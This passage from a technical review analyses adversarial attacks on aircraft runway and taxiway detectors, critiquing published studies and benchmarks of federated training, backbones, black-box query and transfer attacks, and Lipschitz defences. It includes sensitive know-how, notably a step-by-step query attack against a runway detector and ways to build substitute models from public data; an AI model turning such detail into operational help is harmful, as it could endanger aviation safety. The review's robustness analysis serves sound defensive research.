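*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) cites the Lancaster study as showing that federated learning made runway detectors more robust. The table appears to support this, since federated learning lowered the error by 8 to 13 points. But averaging the weights of several networks is unlikely to defend against pixel changes, and the benefit may have come from extra training data.

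The paper does not give the number of images used to train the non-federated versions. If a single client trained each one, it had 2,800 images, compared with 14,000 for the federated versions. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), the company Sherpa.ai measured the effect of such a difference without any attacks. It divided a set of drone photographs unevenly among four simulated drones and trained small YOLO detectors on them. With the best detector, federated training gave an mAP 53 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training on one drone's images. The federated results stayed close to those from pooling all the images in one place. Pooling is usually the benchmark for federated learning, so a non-federated runway network trained on all 14,000 images would probably have done about as well as the federated one.

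The experiment on the number of clients suggests the same explanation. The error fell as Li and colleagues went from two clients to five, then stayed fairly stable up to seven. Five clients with 2,800 images each use nearly the whole training set, leaving fewer than 500 new images for a sixth. Li and colleagues do not say how they divided the images in these runs, but if more data caused the improvement, we would expect it to stop when the data ran out.

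Li and colleagues motivate their work partly by data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training of one client, but their experiments don't test this risk of federated learning. All five clients are honest, and the attacked images are part of the defence. A dishonest client could badly distort a plain average. If four clients return 1.0 for some scale factor and an attacker who controls the fifth wants the shared network to use 2.0, that client only has to return 6.0, since (4 × 1.0 + 6.0) ÷ 5 = 2.0. The problem remains open in aviation. In a call for solutions, IEEE AESS (2026), the aerospace and electronic systems society of the engineering body IEEE, asked for federated learning methods that can detect malicious participants and withstand poisoned updates across avionics and drones.

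### Eleven backbones compared

Li and colleagues also replaced ViT-L/16 with ten other backbones, all first trained on the road images. The errors below are again averages over the seven attacks.

| Backbone | Weights (millions) | Synthetic error | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138.3 | 31.4% | 42.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 68.9 | 29.7% | 38.2% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | 28.5% | 36.8% |
| ResNet101 | 42.8 | 28.1% | 35.6% |
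| Wide ResNet-101 | 126.8 | 28.0% | 35.6% |
| ViT-S | 22.0 | 26.6% | 35.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12.0 | 25.8% | 39.1% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 30.6 | 24.7% | 38.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.0 | 24.0% | 36.3% |
| ViT-B | 86.5 | 23.0% | 33.1% |
| ViT-L | 307.1 | 21.4% | 29.0% |

The three ViT models are transformers, and the rest are convolutional networks, which build features from small groups of neighbouring pixels. The largest transformer did best, but the table does not show that transformers generally resist attacks better. ViT-S and ResNet50 are about the same size, and their scores differ by only 1.9 points on synthetic images and 1.0 on real ones. EfficientNet-B3, with little more than half as many weights as ViT-S, scored higher than it on synthetic images but lower on real ones. Larger versions did better within the ViT and EfficientNet families, but VGG16 came last despite having 138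 million weights.

All eleven networks were tested inside the defended framework, so the table does not show how the backbones would rank without protection. The networks were probably also trained differently. The paper lists scale-and-shift parameters for the three transformers and a dash for every convolutional network, which suggests that only the transformers kept their frozen road-trained weights.

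The ranking may also have little to do with attacks. ViT-L's error is 21.4 per cent under attack and 19.5 per cent on clean images, so about nine tenths of it is present without any attack. Li and colleagues give no clean-image errors for the other backbones. If attacks add about two points to each of those too, the ranking mostly reflects how accurately the networks estimate an aircraft's pose from clean images.

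### Results that do not match

A test of normalisation methods gives a rough idea of how far to trust small differences. Li and colleagues tried all 25 pairings of five methods, one for clean images and one for attacked ones. The pairing they adopted, batch normalisation for clean images and random normalisation for attacked ones, had the lowest error, at 23.4 per cent. The highest was 41.2 per cent. Batch normalisation for both gave 27.5 per cent, and layer normalisation for both, the usual choice in a vision transformer, gave 34.7 per cent.

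Each of these errors covers all 16,268 attacked images, synthetic and real together. The winning pairing is the one in the full method, so its error should agree with the earlier results of 21.4 per cent for synthetic images and 29.0 per cent for real ones. Weighted by the number of images, those give

(15,547 × 21.4 + 721 × 29.0) ÷ 16,268 ≈ 21.7

The table has 23.4 instead, perhaps from a separate training run. If so, two runs of the same method can differ by 1.7 points, nearly as much as the 1.9 points that the attacks add on synthetic images and slightly more than the gap between ViT-L and ViT-B. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the true variation is unknown. The improvement from adversarial feature learning is more than ten times as large and is much less likely to result from random variation in training.

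Li and colleagues also used the test images to choose the design. They had set aside 433 images for validation, but they compared backbones, normalisation methods and client numbers on the attacked test images. Picking the best of 25 pairings on the test set makes the winner look somewhat better than it would on new images.

The paper contains some clear errors. The learning rate is set to drop after 500 and 1,000 epochs, but training lasts only 300. The passage on the number of clients introduces an experiment on network depth and on "PAA blocks", which the method does not contain. These errors do not directly affect the results, but they make it harder to assume that the missing details were handled in the standard way.

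Readers could answer most of these questions from the code, but the paper does not link to any. Lancaster's publication record for *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* lists it as a refereed paper at ICANN 2024, a conference on neural networks, with no code or data attached. Theau and Ducoffe have published their code, including the landing pipeline. *LARD 2.0* mentions the Lancaster study among the work that builds on the data set. Three of the study's five authors later wrote the 2025 review *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*.

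## Black-box attacks, and a simulator search on X-Plane taxiway images

An attacker who does not have a network's weights can still query the network itself or attack a substitute.

### Querying the network

An attacker who can run the detector on altered images can improve a perturbation by trial and error. *Square Attack* (2019) describes an efficient way to do this with classifiers. Against a runway detector, the attacker could try to lower the highest confidence of any candidate box on the runway. The search would go as follows:

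1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes, each of which raises or lowers the pixel values by the full ε.
2. The attacker runs the detector and notes the confidence, say 0.90.
3. The attacker picks a square at a random position and replaces the perturbation inside it with a new random choice of +ε or −ε for each colour.
4. The attacker runs the detector again. If the confidence has fallen to 0.88, the square stays. If it has risen, the attacker restores what was there before.
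5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it. This makes it a useful check even for developers, who can run white-box attacks.

The published tests attacked classifiers of everyday photographs, not detectors, with ε = 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. A distant runway may be harder to hit with random squares. In a 256-by-256 image, a 57-by-57-pixel square touches a 7-by-10-pixel runway box about one time in ten, but a 10-by-10-pixel square touches it only about one time in 200. Most of the later queries would therefore change only the background. An attacker could avoid this by searching only near the runway.

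At Daedalean's six images a second, a thousand queries would take almost three minutes, and in flight the view would keep changing, so the attacker would realistically need a copy of the system on the ground. The copy would also have to reveal the network's raw outputs or probabilities, which query attacks usually rely on, as *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) points out. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a collection of black-box attacks, also includes decision-based attacks, which need only the network's final answer. With Daedalean's system, that would be whether the runway thumbnail appears on the pilot's display, which gives the attacker much less information per query than a confidence score.

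### Attacking a substitute

A transfer attack can work without any access to the target. The attacker finds the perturbation δ within ε that maximises the loss of a substitute network f′ on x + δ, then gives x + δ to the target network f. According to *BlackboxBench*, the attack can succeed even if the two networks have very different architectures, as long as they perform the same task.

Transfer is possible because networks trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features, so their gradients partly agree. In the earlier FGSM illustration, a change of one grey level moved the runway's confidence logit by 3.86, because every pixel moved in the harmful direction. Suppose that the substitute's gradient has the correct sign for only 60 per cent of the pixels, and that all gradients are the same size. The other 40 per cent then work against the attack, leaving a fifth of the effect:

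(0.60 − 0.40) × 3.86 ≈ 0.77

The runway's probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.81. But at eight grey levels, if the network stays linear, the logit moves by about 6.2 and the probability falls to 0.02. The perturbation is far more effective than random noise, even though agreement on 60 per cent of the pixels is slightly better than chance.

Query attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks, according to *RobustBlack* (2024). *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) reports that adding queries to the target improved its transfer attack by 5.1 per cent overall.

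The attacker needs suitable training images to build a substitute. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes how the pioneering attack of this type generated synthetic inputs and used the results to fool online machine-learning services. For runways, suitable images are already public. *BARS* (2022) offers 10,256 labelled images from X-Plane, and the second version of LARD has about 110,000 from five image sources. Zouzou and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained YOLO models on LARD, and an attacker could do the same.

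An attacker may not need to train a model, because *LARD 2.0* comes with trained detectors to download, including a YOLOv8 model with an mAP of 96.7 per cent at an IoU of 0.5. Its image generator accepts any list of camera positions, so an attacker could render approaches to a particular runway and prepare perturbations for them. The rendered images would still have to match the real camera images closely enough for the perturbations to work.

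### Shared training data and transfer

An aircraft manufacturer may train its detector on private images, so it matters how well attacks transfer between networks trained on different data. The best evidence comes from ship detection. *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues, 2025) tested this transfer on networks that, like a runway detector, had only one class, "maritime object".

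They trained a larger and a smaller version of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on three public image sets, separately and in every combination. ABOships-PLUS contains mostly small ships filmed from a sightseeing boat, SeaShips contains mostly large ones, and SMD-Plus, from Singapore, contains a mixture. Six architectures and seven training sets gave 42 networks. Each network served as the substitute in attacks on all 42, including itself, for a total of 1,764 attacks.

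The attack was a version of PGD that creates false ship detections. It took ten steps of two grey levels each, with ε = 8/255. Manasut and colleagues measured the damage as the share of the target's original mAP at an IoU of 0.5 that the attack removed. The table shows the average damage from attacks made with substitutes trained on a single image set. The last column is calculated from the other two.

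| Substitute's training set | All targets | Targets with no shared data | Targets with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 13.5% | 2.2% | 21.9% |
| SeaShips | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| SMD-Plus | 9.1% | 7.4% | 10.3% |

Attacks built with an ABOships-PLUS substitute were ten times as damaging to targets that shared the substitute's data, but much of that difference probably comes from the targets themselves. The targets that shared data were the networks trained and tested on ABOships-PLUS. These networks lost the most mAP, which Manasut and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small ships and confusing backgrounds.

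Averaging over the three rows largely removes this bias, because each image set then appears equally often among the targets. The average damage is 12.5 per cent with shared data and 5.3 per cent without. The first figure includes 18 white-box attacks, in which the same network was both source and target. Even if each had removed the target's entire mAP, the remaining attacks would still average 8.7 per cent. Shared data made transfer roughly twice as damaging, although SeaShips alone shows no benefit.

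Substitutes trained on all three sets did more damage than those trained on one (11.2 per cent against 9.4 per cent). But when the substitute and target shared no data, substitutes trained on two sets did not do significantly better than those trained on one. More data seems to help mainly by making overlap with the target's data more likely. Without overlap, the substitute's architecture made no significant difference either.

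A loss of 5 per cent is small for a change of eight grey levels, but the attack did not use techniques designed to improve transfer, such as mixing other images into the target image. All the networks were YOLO models, so the results do not cover transfer between convolutional and transformer detectors.

If runway detectors behave like ship detectors, attacks built on a substitute network trained on LARD would work best against other networks trained on LARD. A manufacturer that trains on its own images would have some protection, but could lose part of that protection by adding LARD to its training data.

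### No published attack on approach images

Nobody appears to have published a query attack or a deliberate transfer attack on a runway detector using approach images. *LARD 2.0* surveys research that uses the first version of LARD and lists only one adversarial study, *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, which uses attacks that are normally white-box.

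*LARD 2.0* provides eleven YOLOv11 models that differ only in the sources of their training images, so researchers could run a first test of how well attacks transfer between models without training any themselves. They would have to allow for the overlap between the five sources, which show largely the same airports from the same camera positions.

The closest published work is a black-box search on a complete landing system. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) simulated a Beechcraft Baron 58 landing at Ann Arbor in X-Plane. A YOLO network trained on 450 simulator images found the runway. Conventional software then located the runway's corners by comparing the view with stored reference images, and a solver computed the aircraft's position. The researchers used the search tool Breach to look for conditions under which the aircraft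 would break limits on its speed and flight path.

Breach changed the controller's position and motion data or the aircraft's starting point, not the image pixels. Its results still suggest how large an error a pixel attack would need to cause. With true positions from the simulator, the controller tolerated added errors of up to 6.5 metres sideways or 15 per cent in distance. The camera system's average sideways error was 0.28 metres, so an attack might have to increase it more than twentyfold. This estimate is rough because Shoouri and colleagues limited Breach to five samples at each error size, and a more thorough search might find failures from smaller errors.

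They also started the aircraft up to 10 metres off its ideal path, both sideways and vertically. With true positions, the aircraft could recover from vertical offsets between −9 and +8 metres. With the camera in control, that range shrank to between −7 and +6 metres. The camera system usually failed when the aircraft swung so severely that the runway left the picture.

### Pixel changes on the taxiway

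An earlier study, *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), did change the pixels, but for an aircraft on the ground. It simulated a Cessna Caravan taxiing in X-Plane at 5 metres a second. A wing camera took one picture a second, and a neural network used the pictures to steer. The network did not have to find a runway in the distance, so the study is only indirect evidence about runway detectors.

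Software first cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the picture to grey and divided it into 128 blocks. It averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each block, which gave an image of 8 by 16 pixels, and then shifted the values so that their average was 0.5. The network, with only 32 ReLUs, estimated the distance d from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. A simple formula gave the rudder command:

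r = 0.015d + 0.008θ

The system worked well without disturbances. In 400 runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft started up to 5 metres off the centreline and 20 degrees off its heading. After 20 seconds it was never more than about a metre from the centreline.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Here, failure meant the aircraft was more than 10 metres from the centreline. Choosing 128 pixel changes every second would have made the search far too large, so Julian and colleagues reduced each choice to one number, δ. The size of δ limited how much any pixel could change, and its sign determined whether the disturbance should push the rudder command up or down. The verifier Marabou then found the pixel changes within that limit that moved the command furthest in that direction. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues later used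 Marabou on the Airbus taxiing classifier.

The search treated the simulator as a black box, but Marabou needs the network's weights, so the individual disturbances are white-box attacks.

A reinforcement learning program chose the sequence of δ values. Its reward at each step was the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood, which penalized small disturbances less than large ones. If the run ended without a failure, the program received a large penalty that grew with the aircraft's remaining distance from failure. The main method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible sequences and mostly explores promising branches while still trying others. The table shows its results. A total log-likelihood closer to zero means a more likely sequence.

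| Choices of δ per step | Largest δ | In grey levels | Failure found | Steps | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 5.1 | No | – | – |
| 2 | 0.027 | 6.9 | No | – | – |
| 2 | 0.028 | 7.1 | Yes | 26 | −125.8 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 7.4 | Yes | 24 | −123.0 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 8.9 | Yes | 21 | −147.9 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 10.2 | Yes | 11 | −98.1 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 8.9 | Yes | 35 | −215.9 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 8.9 | Yes | 35 | −213.9 |
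| 6 | 0.035 | 8.9 | Yes | 46 | −249.5 |

At 0.04, pushing the aircraft left at every step drove it off the taxiway. At 0.035 a constant push was not enough, but the search forced the aircraft off by steering it right first and then sharply left. With six choices per step, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway. A second method, deep Q-learning, took 24 to 36 hours instead of one to six, but learned to cause failures from many starting positions.

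Random noise was far less effective. Julian and colleagues drew 5,000 random patterns at each step and used the one that changed the rudder command the most. With the noise limited to 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline.

Tree search found a failure in seven of nine settings, and deep Q-learning found one in all three settings where it was tested. Each success shows only that a harmful sequence exists, and the study does not report how often the aircraft left the taxiway.

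The likelihoods are also of little use for judging what would happen with real cameras, because they depend only on the size of the largest pixel change. A computed pattern counts as just as likely as random noise of the same size. The search also did not always find the most likely sequence. With six choices per step, it returned a sequence that scored −249.5, even though the two-choice sequence that scored −147.9 was still available.

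### Gaps between the centreline dashes

Julian and colleagues found two clues to the network's weaknesses. They converted the disturbances back into full-size pictures and saw that these darkened the taxiway's edge lines until the lines were hard to see. The aircraft also crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes, and the disturbances changed the rudder command much more at those moments than before.

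To test the second clue, they replayed the learned attack from different points along the taxiway, which changed where the aircraft met the dashes. The aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway when it crossed in a gap between dashes, but stayed on the taxiway when it crossed elsewhere.

The way the software shrinks the picture probably explains this. It averages only the brightest pixels in each block, so a painted dash produces a bright cell that a change of nine grey levels can hardly hide. In a gap between dashes, the nearby cells contain only tarmac, and the network relies more on the thin edge lines, which the attack has dimmed. The same attack could therefore succeed or fail depending on where the aircraft was when the camera took the picture.

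### Taxiing studies since then

Most later studies of taxiing networks changed the scene instead of individual pixels. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) tested another network, TaxiNet, in more than 4,000 simulated runs with random weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft met the centreline-tracking requirement in 55.2 per cent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. Unlike the stress-testing results, these figures are failure rates, and none of the runs involved an attack.

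TaxiNet also has trouble with painted lines. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that it was particularly unsafe near the sides of the runway. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that it sometimes mistook other runway markings for the centreline. In some cases the aircraft drifted into a failure even though the error on each image was small, so a test that scores images one at a time would miss these cases.

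Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, used gradients to create harmful taxiing scenes. Their method changes a compressed description of the scene, from which a second network generates the image. The resulting scenes blurred the centreline as fog would. Agarwal and Chinchali then retrained the steering system on these scenes and tested it on night images, which were not in its training data. Its control cost, a measure that combines tracking errors and steering effort, was 36.2 per cent lower than after ordinary training with random blur, brightness and contrast changes. However, the network that generated the scenes had been trained on night images, so some information about darkness may have reached the steering system through those scenes.

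## Detector families compared under the same attacks

In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues made the most direct comparison of runway detectors under attack, running the same white-box attacks on SSD and FCOS. SSD starts from a fixed set of template boxes, called anchors, and adjusts them to fit the runway. FCOS predicts a box directly from each location in its feature maps, without anchors. Both used a VGG backbone, an older convolutional design.

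The detectors were trained on about 57,000 synthetic images from *LARD 2.0*, resized to 1024 by 1024 pixels because distant runways are small. Four attacks were run on 1,000 of the roughly 52,000 test images. Two PGD attacks raised the loss for confidence and for box position, and two others created false runways or made the real one vanish. The table gives mAP in per cent at an IoU of 0.5. The last three rows show versions of the detectors redesigned to resist attacks.

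| Detector | Clean | Confidence | Position | False runways | Vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 34.8 | 24.4 |
| LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| LipFCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 82.4 |

The clean scores cover the whole test set and the attacked scores only 1,000 images, but the drops are far too large for that difference to explain. Neither ordinary detector is clearly the better choice. FCOS held up better against the confidence attack and SSD against the vanishing attack, while the position attack reduced both detectors' scores to almost zero.

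The position attack was the most damaging for all five networks, and it is designed to cause the kind of failure that Balduzzi and colleagues consider most dangerous. However, mAP does not measure how far the boxes moved, and a landing system that enlarges the box before cropping might still work if the shift is small.

The changes were tiny. Lébé and colleagues limited the L2 size of the whole perturbation to 1.0, instead of limiting each pixel separately. The image has 3,145,728 values, so a perturbation spread evenly over it would change each one by

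1 ÷ √3,145,728 ≈ 0.00056

or about a seventh of a grey level. Rounding to 8 bits would erase that. But an attacker could also spend the whole budget on changing 65,025 values by one full grey level each, enough to cover a square of 147 by 147 pixels around a distant runway. Those changes would survive rounding.

Runways were easier to attack than road traffic, and high accuracy on clean images did not protect the detectors. On KITTI, a set of street images with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the same attacks with the same budget and resolution reduced SSD's mAP from 79.8 per cent on clean images to between 21 and 33 per cent. One likely reason is that the attacker can use the whole budget on the one very small runway in a typical approach image, but has to divide it among several objects of different sizes in a typical street scene.

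### Limiting how far the output can move

The redesigned detectors limit how strongly the output can react to any change in the image. A network f is L-Lipschitz if, for every image x and perturbation δ,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

where both sizes are L2 sizes. The limits of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a difference could together enlarge it 1,024 times. Lébé and colleagues therefore constrain the weights so that a layer cannot enlarge a difference at all. They also replace the ReLUs with an operation that sorts values within small groups, which loses less information than setting negative values to zero.

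Suppose a detector with L = 1 gives the runway a confidence logit of 2.2, which is a probability of 0.90. A perturbation of size 1.0 can lower the logit to no less than 1.2, so the probability stays above 0.76. If the detection threshold is 0.25, a perturbation of this size cannot make the detector miss the runway.

The actual detectors do not have this guarantee. One pooling layer in LipSSD can triple a difference in its input, and the layers that predict the box have no limit because it is unclear how well constrained networks can predict coordinates. SLipSSD also scales up the output of each layer, which loosens the limit to gain accuracy. The unconstrained box layers may explain why LipFCOS kept 82.4 per cent under the vanishing attack but only 37.4 per cent under the position attack. They cannot fully explain the results, since LipSSD did about equally badly under the confidence and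 position attacks.

LipFCOS was the most robust of the five but lost nearly eight points on clean images, while LipSSD lost almost none. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD but runs just as fast. In the examples Lébé and colleagues show, perturbations that create false runways in SSD look like shapeless noise, whereas those that succeed against LipSSD tend to follow runway-like structures in the image. To fool LipSSD, an attacker may therefore have to draw something that resembles a runway.

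### Seven detectors on everyday photographs

Nobody appears to have published comparable scores for a YOLO, Faster R-CNN or transformer runway detector. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* includes transformer backbones, but it reports pose errors, which cannot be converted into AP. The best evidence for the other families comes from Winter and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark, which uses photographs of everyday objects.

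The comparison covers seven detectors trained on COCO, a large photograph collection, and tested on the Pascal VOC 2007 test images. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. DETR and DINO use transformers to output the boxes directly. The table covers two of the four attacks. EBAD is designed to change objects' labels and alters each pixel by up to 30 grey levels. OSFD, which doesn't target a particular error, suppresses the internal features a detector relies on most, strengthens those around them, and changes pixels by up to seven levels. Each OSFD column is labelled with the network used to compute the attack, and all losses are percentages of the clean mAP.

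| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | EBAD | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Faster R-CNN | OSFD, Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
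| YOLOX-l | CSPNet | 87.5 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to modern transformers. Their results support this for DINO, but not for transformers in general. DETR and Mask R-CNN with a Swin-T transformer backbone both lost about as much as the convolutional detectors under OSFD.

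The backbone seems to affect how well an attack transfers more than the part that outputs the boxes does. DETR, FCOS and Faster R-CNN all use ResNet-50, and each lost more than 93 per cent of its mAP under the OSFD attack computed on Faster R-CNN. DINO lost the most mAP under the attack computed on Mask R-CNN, the only source network with a Swin backbone. DINO also has the largest backbone of the seven detectors and the best clean score. The benchmark never used DINO as a source, so the results don't show how it performs under white-box attacks.

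White-box attacks can work on transformers. When Winter and colleagues used AFOG, an attack designed for transformers, with changes of up to 30 grey levels, DETR's mAP fell to 13.2 per cent. It recovered to 66.6 per cent when they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions. Many landing systems crop and rescale the camera image before passing it to a network, which would similarly weaken an attack by someone who can alter only the full image.

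Much of the damage from EBAD is irrelevant to a runway detector with a single class. Winter and colleagues also calculated AP with all classes merged into one, so that only location counts. By that measure, EBAD reduced YOLOv3's AP by 19.5 per cent instead of 74.5 per cent. OSFD still reduced YOLOv3's AP by 93.5 per cent and DINO's by 29.9 per cent. Attacks like OSFD are therefore the ones to try first on runway detectors.

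Manasut and colleagues measured small losses when they transferred attacks between ship detectors, but this may partly reflect their use of TOG, a family of attacks from 2020 that transfers badly. In the benchmark, an untargeted TOG attack cut the mAP of the YOLOv3 network it was computed on from 78.7 to 1.9 per cent. On another implementation of YOLOv3, the same attack only lowered mAP from 75.8 to 59.5 per cent. A runway detector that resists transferred TOG attacks could still fail against OSFD. However, all seven detectors in the benchmark were trained on COCO, so the benchmark does not show whether OSFD also works between networks trained on different data.

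### A common measure of visibility

Attacks that limit pixel changes in different ways are hard to compare. Winter and colleagues use LPIPS, which passes the original and altered images through a network trained on photographs and measures how far apart their features are. Identical images score 0. The team found that changes were hard to see at scores below about 0.2 and visible above 0.3.

EBAD averaged 0.11 with pixel changes limited to 10 grey levels and 0.40 with a limit of 30. OSFD computed on YOLOv3 averaged 0.20 with a limit of only seven. Winter and colleagues take this as evidence that the largest pixel change poorly predicts what people notice.

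The OSFD figure probably overstates the attack's visibility, because OSFD resizes images and Winter and colleagues resized them back before measuring. A VOC photograph is at most 500 pixels on a side, so it has at most 750,000 colour values. Changing every value by seven levels gives an L2 size of at most 7 × √750,000, or about 6,062. The measured average was 8,256, so part of the measured change must come from the resizing. Even so, OSFD was less visible than EBAD at 30 levels and far more damaging.

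For runways, how visible an attack is matters only if a pilot looks at the image, and Daedalean's system shows just a small thumbnail. The benchmark's running times are a more serious obstacle. OSFD took 44 seconds per image on a graphics card and EBAD took 17, so neither could keep up with six images a second.

### Newer and larger YOLO versions

Most published runway detectors belong to the YOLO family. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2025), in *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models*, compared 42 YOLO models of various versions and sizes on 5,000 COCO photographs, resized to 640 by 640 pixels. They attacked the models with FGSM and ten-step PGD, with ε from 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows a selection, with losses in percentage points of mAP. The last column gives the FGSM loss at ε = 0.1 as a share of the clean score.

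| Model | Clean mAP | FGSM, 0.03 | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 0.1 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 27.8 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 23% |
| YOLOv5, smallest | 31.1 | 1.4 | 11.1 | 8.0 | 36% |
| YOLOv5, largest | 49.9 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 17% |
| YOLOX, largest | 35.4 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 12% |
| YOLOv8, smallest | 33.8 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 7.8 | 33% |
| YOLOv8, largest | 50.7 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 14% |
| YOLOv11, smallest | 36.8 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 33% |
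| YOLOv11, largest | 51.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 13% |

Model size made more difference than YOLO version. The smallest models lost about a third of their mAP, while the largest lost between an eighth and a sixth. Among the largest models, YOLOv11 did slightly better than YOLOv5, but the smallest YOLOv11 was hardly better than the smallest YOLOv5.

Apostolidis and Papakostas name YOLOX as the most robust version because it lost the fewest points under attack, but it also started from a lower score. Resizing the images had already cut the largest YOLOX from 51.1 to 35.4 per cent, while the largest YOLOv11 lost only about three points. Under attack, the two kept about the same share of their clean scores, and YOLOv11 was still far more accurate, at 45.1 per cent against 31.1. YOLOX's large drop after resizing suggests that the resized images did not suit its usual preprocessing.

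They suggest that YOLOX's robustness comes mainly from SimOTA, its rule for matching predicted boxes to real objects during training, since later versions share its other main features. They did not test this by training YOLOX without SimOTA. One of the shared features is the lack of anchors. YOLO-RWY, a runway detector that *LARD 2.0* describes, also has no anchors, but that is not evidence that it would be robust. Under Winter and colleagues' OSFD attacks, YOLOX lost 70 to 84 per cent of its mAP.

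These losses are small because the attacks were weak. At ε = 0.03, almost eight grey levels, no model lost more than 1.5 points, whereas Lébé and colleagues reduced SSD's mAP almost to zero with an average change of less than one grey level. Apostolidis and Papakostas describe their attacks as black-box, but they list no substitute network in their attack settings. PGD also did less damage than FGSM, perhaps because its step size of 0.1 was at least as large as ε in every test, which removed the advantage of taking small steps. The ranking may therefore reflect how well each model tolerates noise, and does not show how the models would perform against an attacker who had their weights.

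The breakdown by object size is more useful for runways. FGSM reduced detection of small objects most in YOLOX, YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, but not in YOLOv10 or YOLOv11. COCO defines a small object as one that covers fewer than 1,024 pixels, so all the runways in Cohen and colleagues' test, at 70 to 706 pixels, would count as small. Raising the image resolution from 640 by 640 to 1024 by 1024 pixels makes the runway larger, but it also gives an attacker about 2.6 times as many values to change.

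### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues also tested which attacked images are best for training. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on attacked photographs and measured its mAP on several attacks. One of these was CAA, another attack on labels, which none of the networks below were trained on. EBAD's limit in grey levels is in brackets.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA | EBAD (30) | EBAD (50) | OSFD |
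|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 32.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD (50) | 68.7 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (50) | 73.0 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on a mixture of three quarters OSFD and one quarter EBAD protected best overall. It protected against OSFD nearly as well as training on OSFD alone and added 11 points against the strongest EBAD attack, but lowered the score on clean images by 2.8 points. With Faster R-CNN, the drop on clean images was about six points. Adding clean images to the training set improved accuracy little and weakened the protection. When only a quarter of the training images were attacked with CAA, mAP under OSFD was 23 per cent, compared with 53 per cent when all of them were.

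Fine-tuning probably protects the networks much less than the table suggests. Several fine-tuned networks scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The network trained on EBAD, for instance, reached 70.0 per cent on images that EBAD had changed by up to 10 levels, against 68.7 per cent on clean images. An attack computed for that network should not improve its score. The attacked images were presumably computed once, for the original YOLOv3, so the fine-tuned networks were tested only on transferred perturbations. When Lébé and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained SSD directly, its mAP fell much further.

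A runway detector would also gain less from this mixture, because training on EBAD mainly helps a network keep its labels correct. When scoring considers only location, training on mixtures of OSFD and EBAD gained about six points over training on OSFD alone against the strongest EBAD attack. An equivalent mixture for a single-class detector might combine attacks that hide the runway with attacks that shift its box, but nobody seems to have tried this on approach images.

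### One pattern for a whole approach

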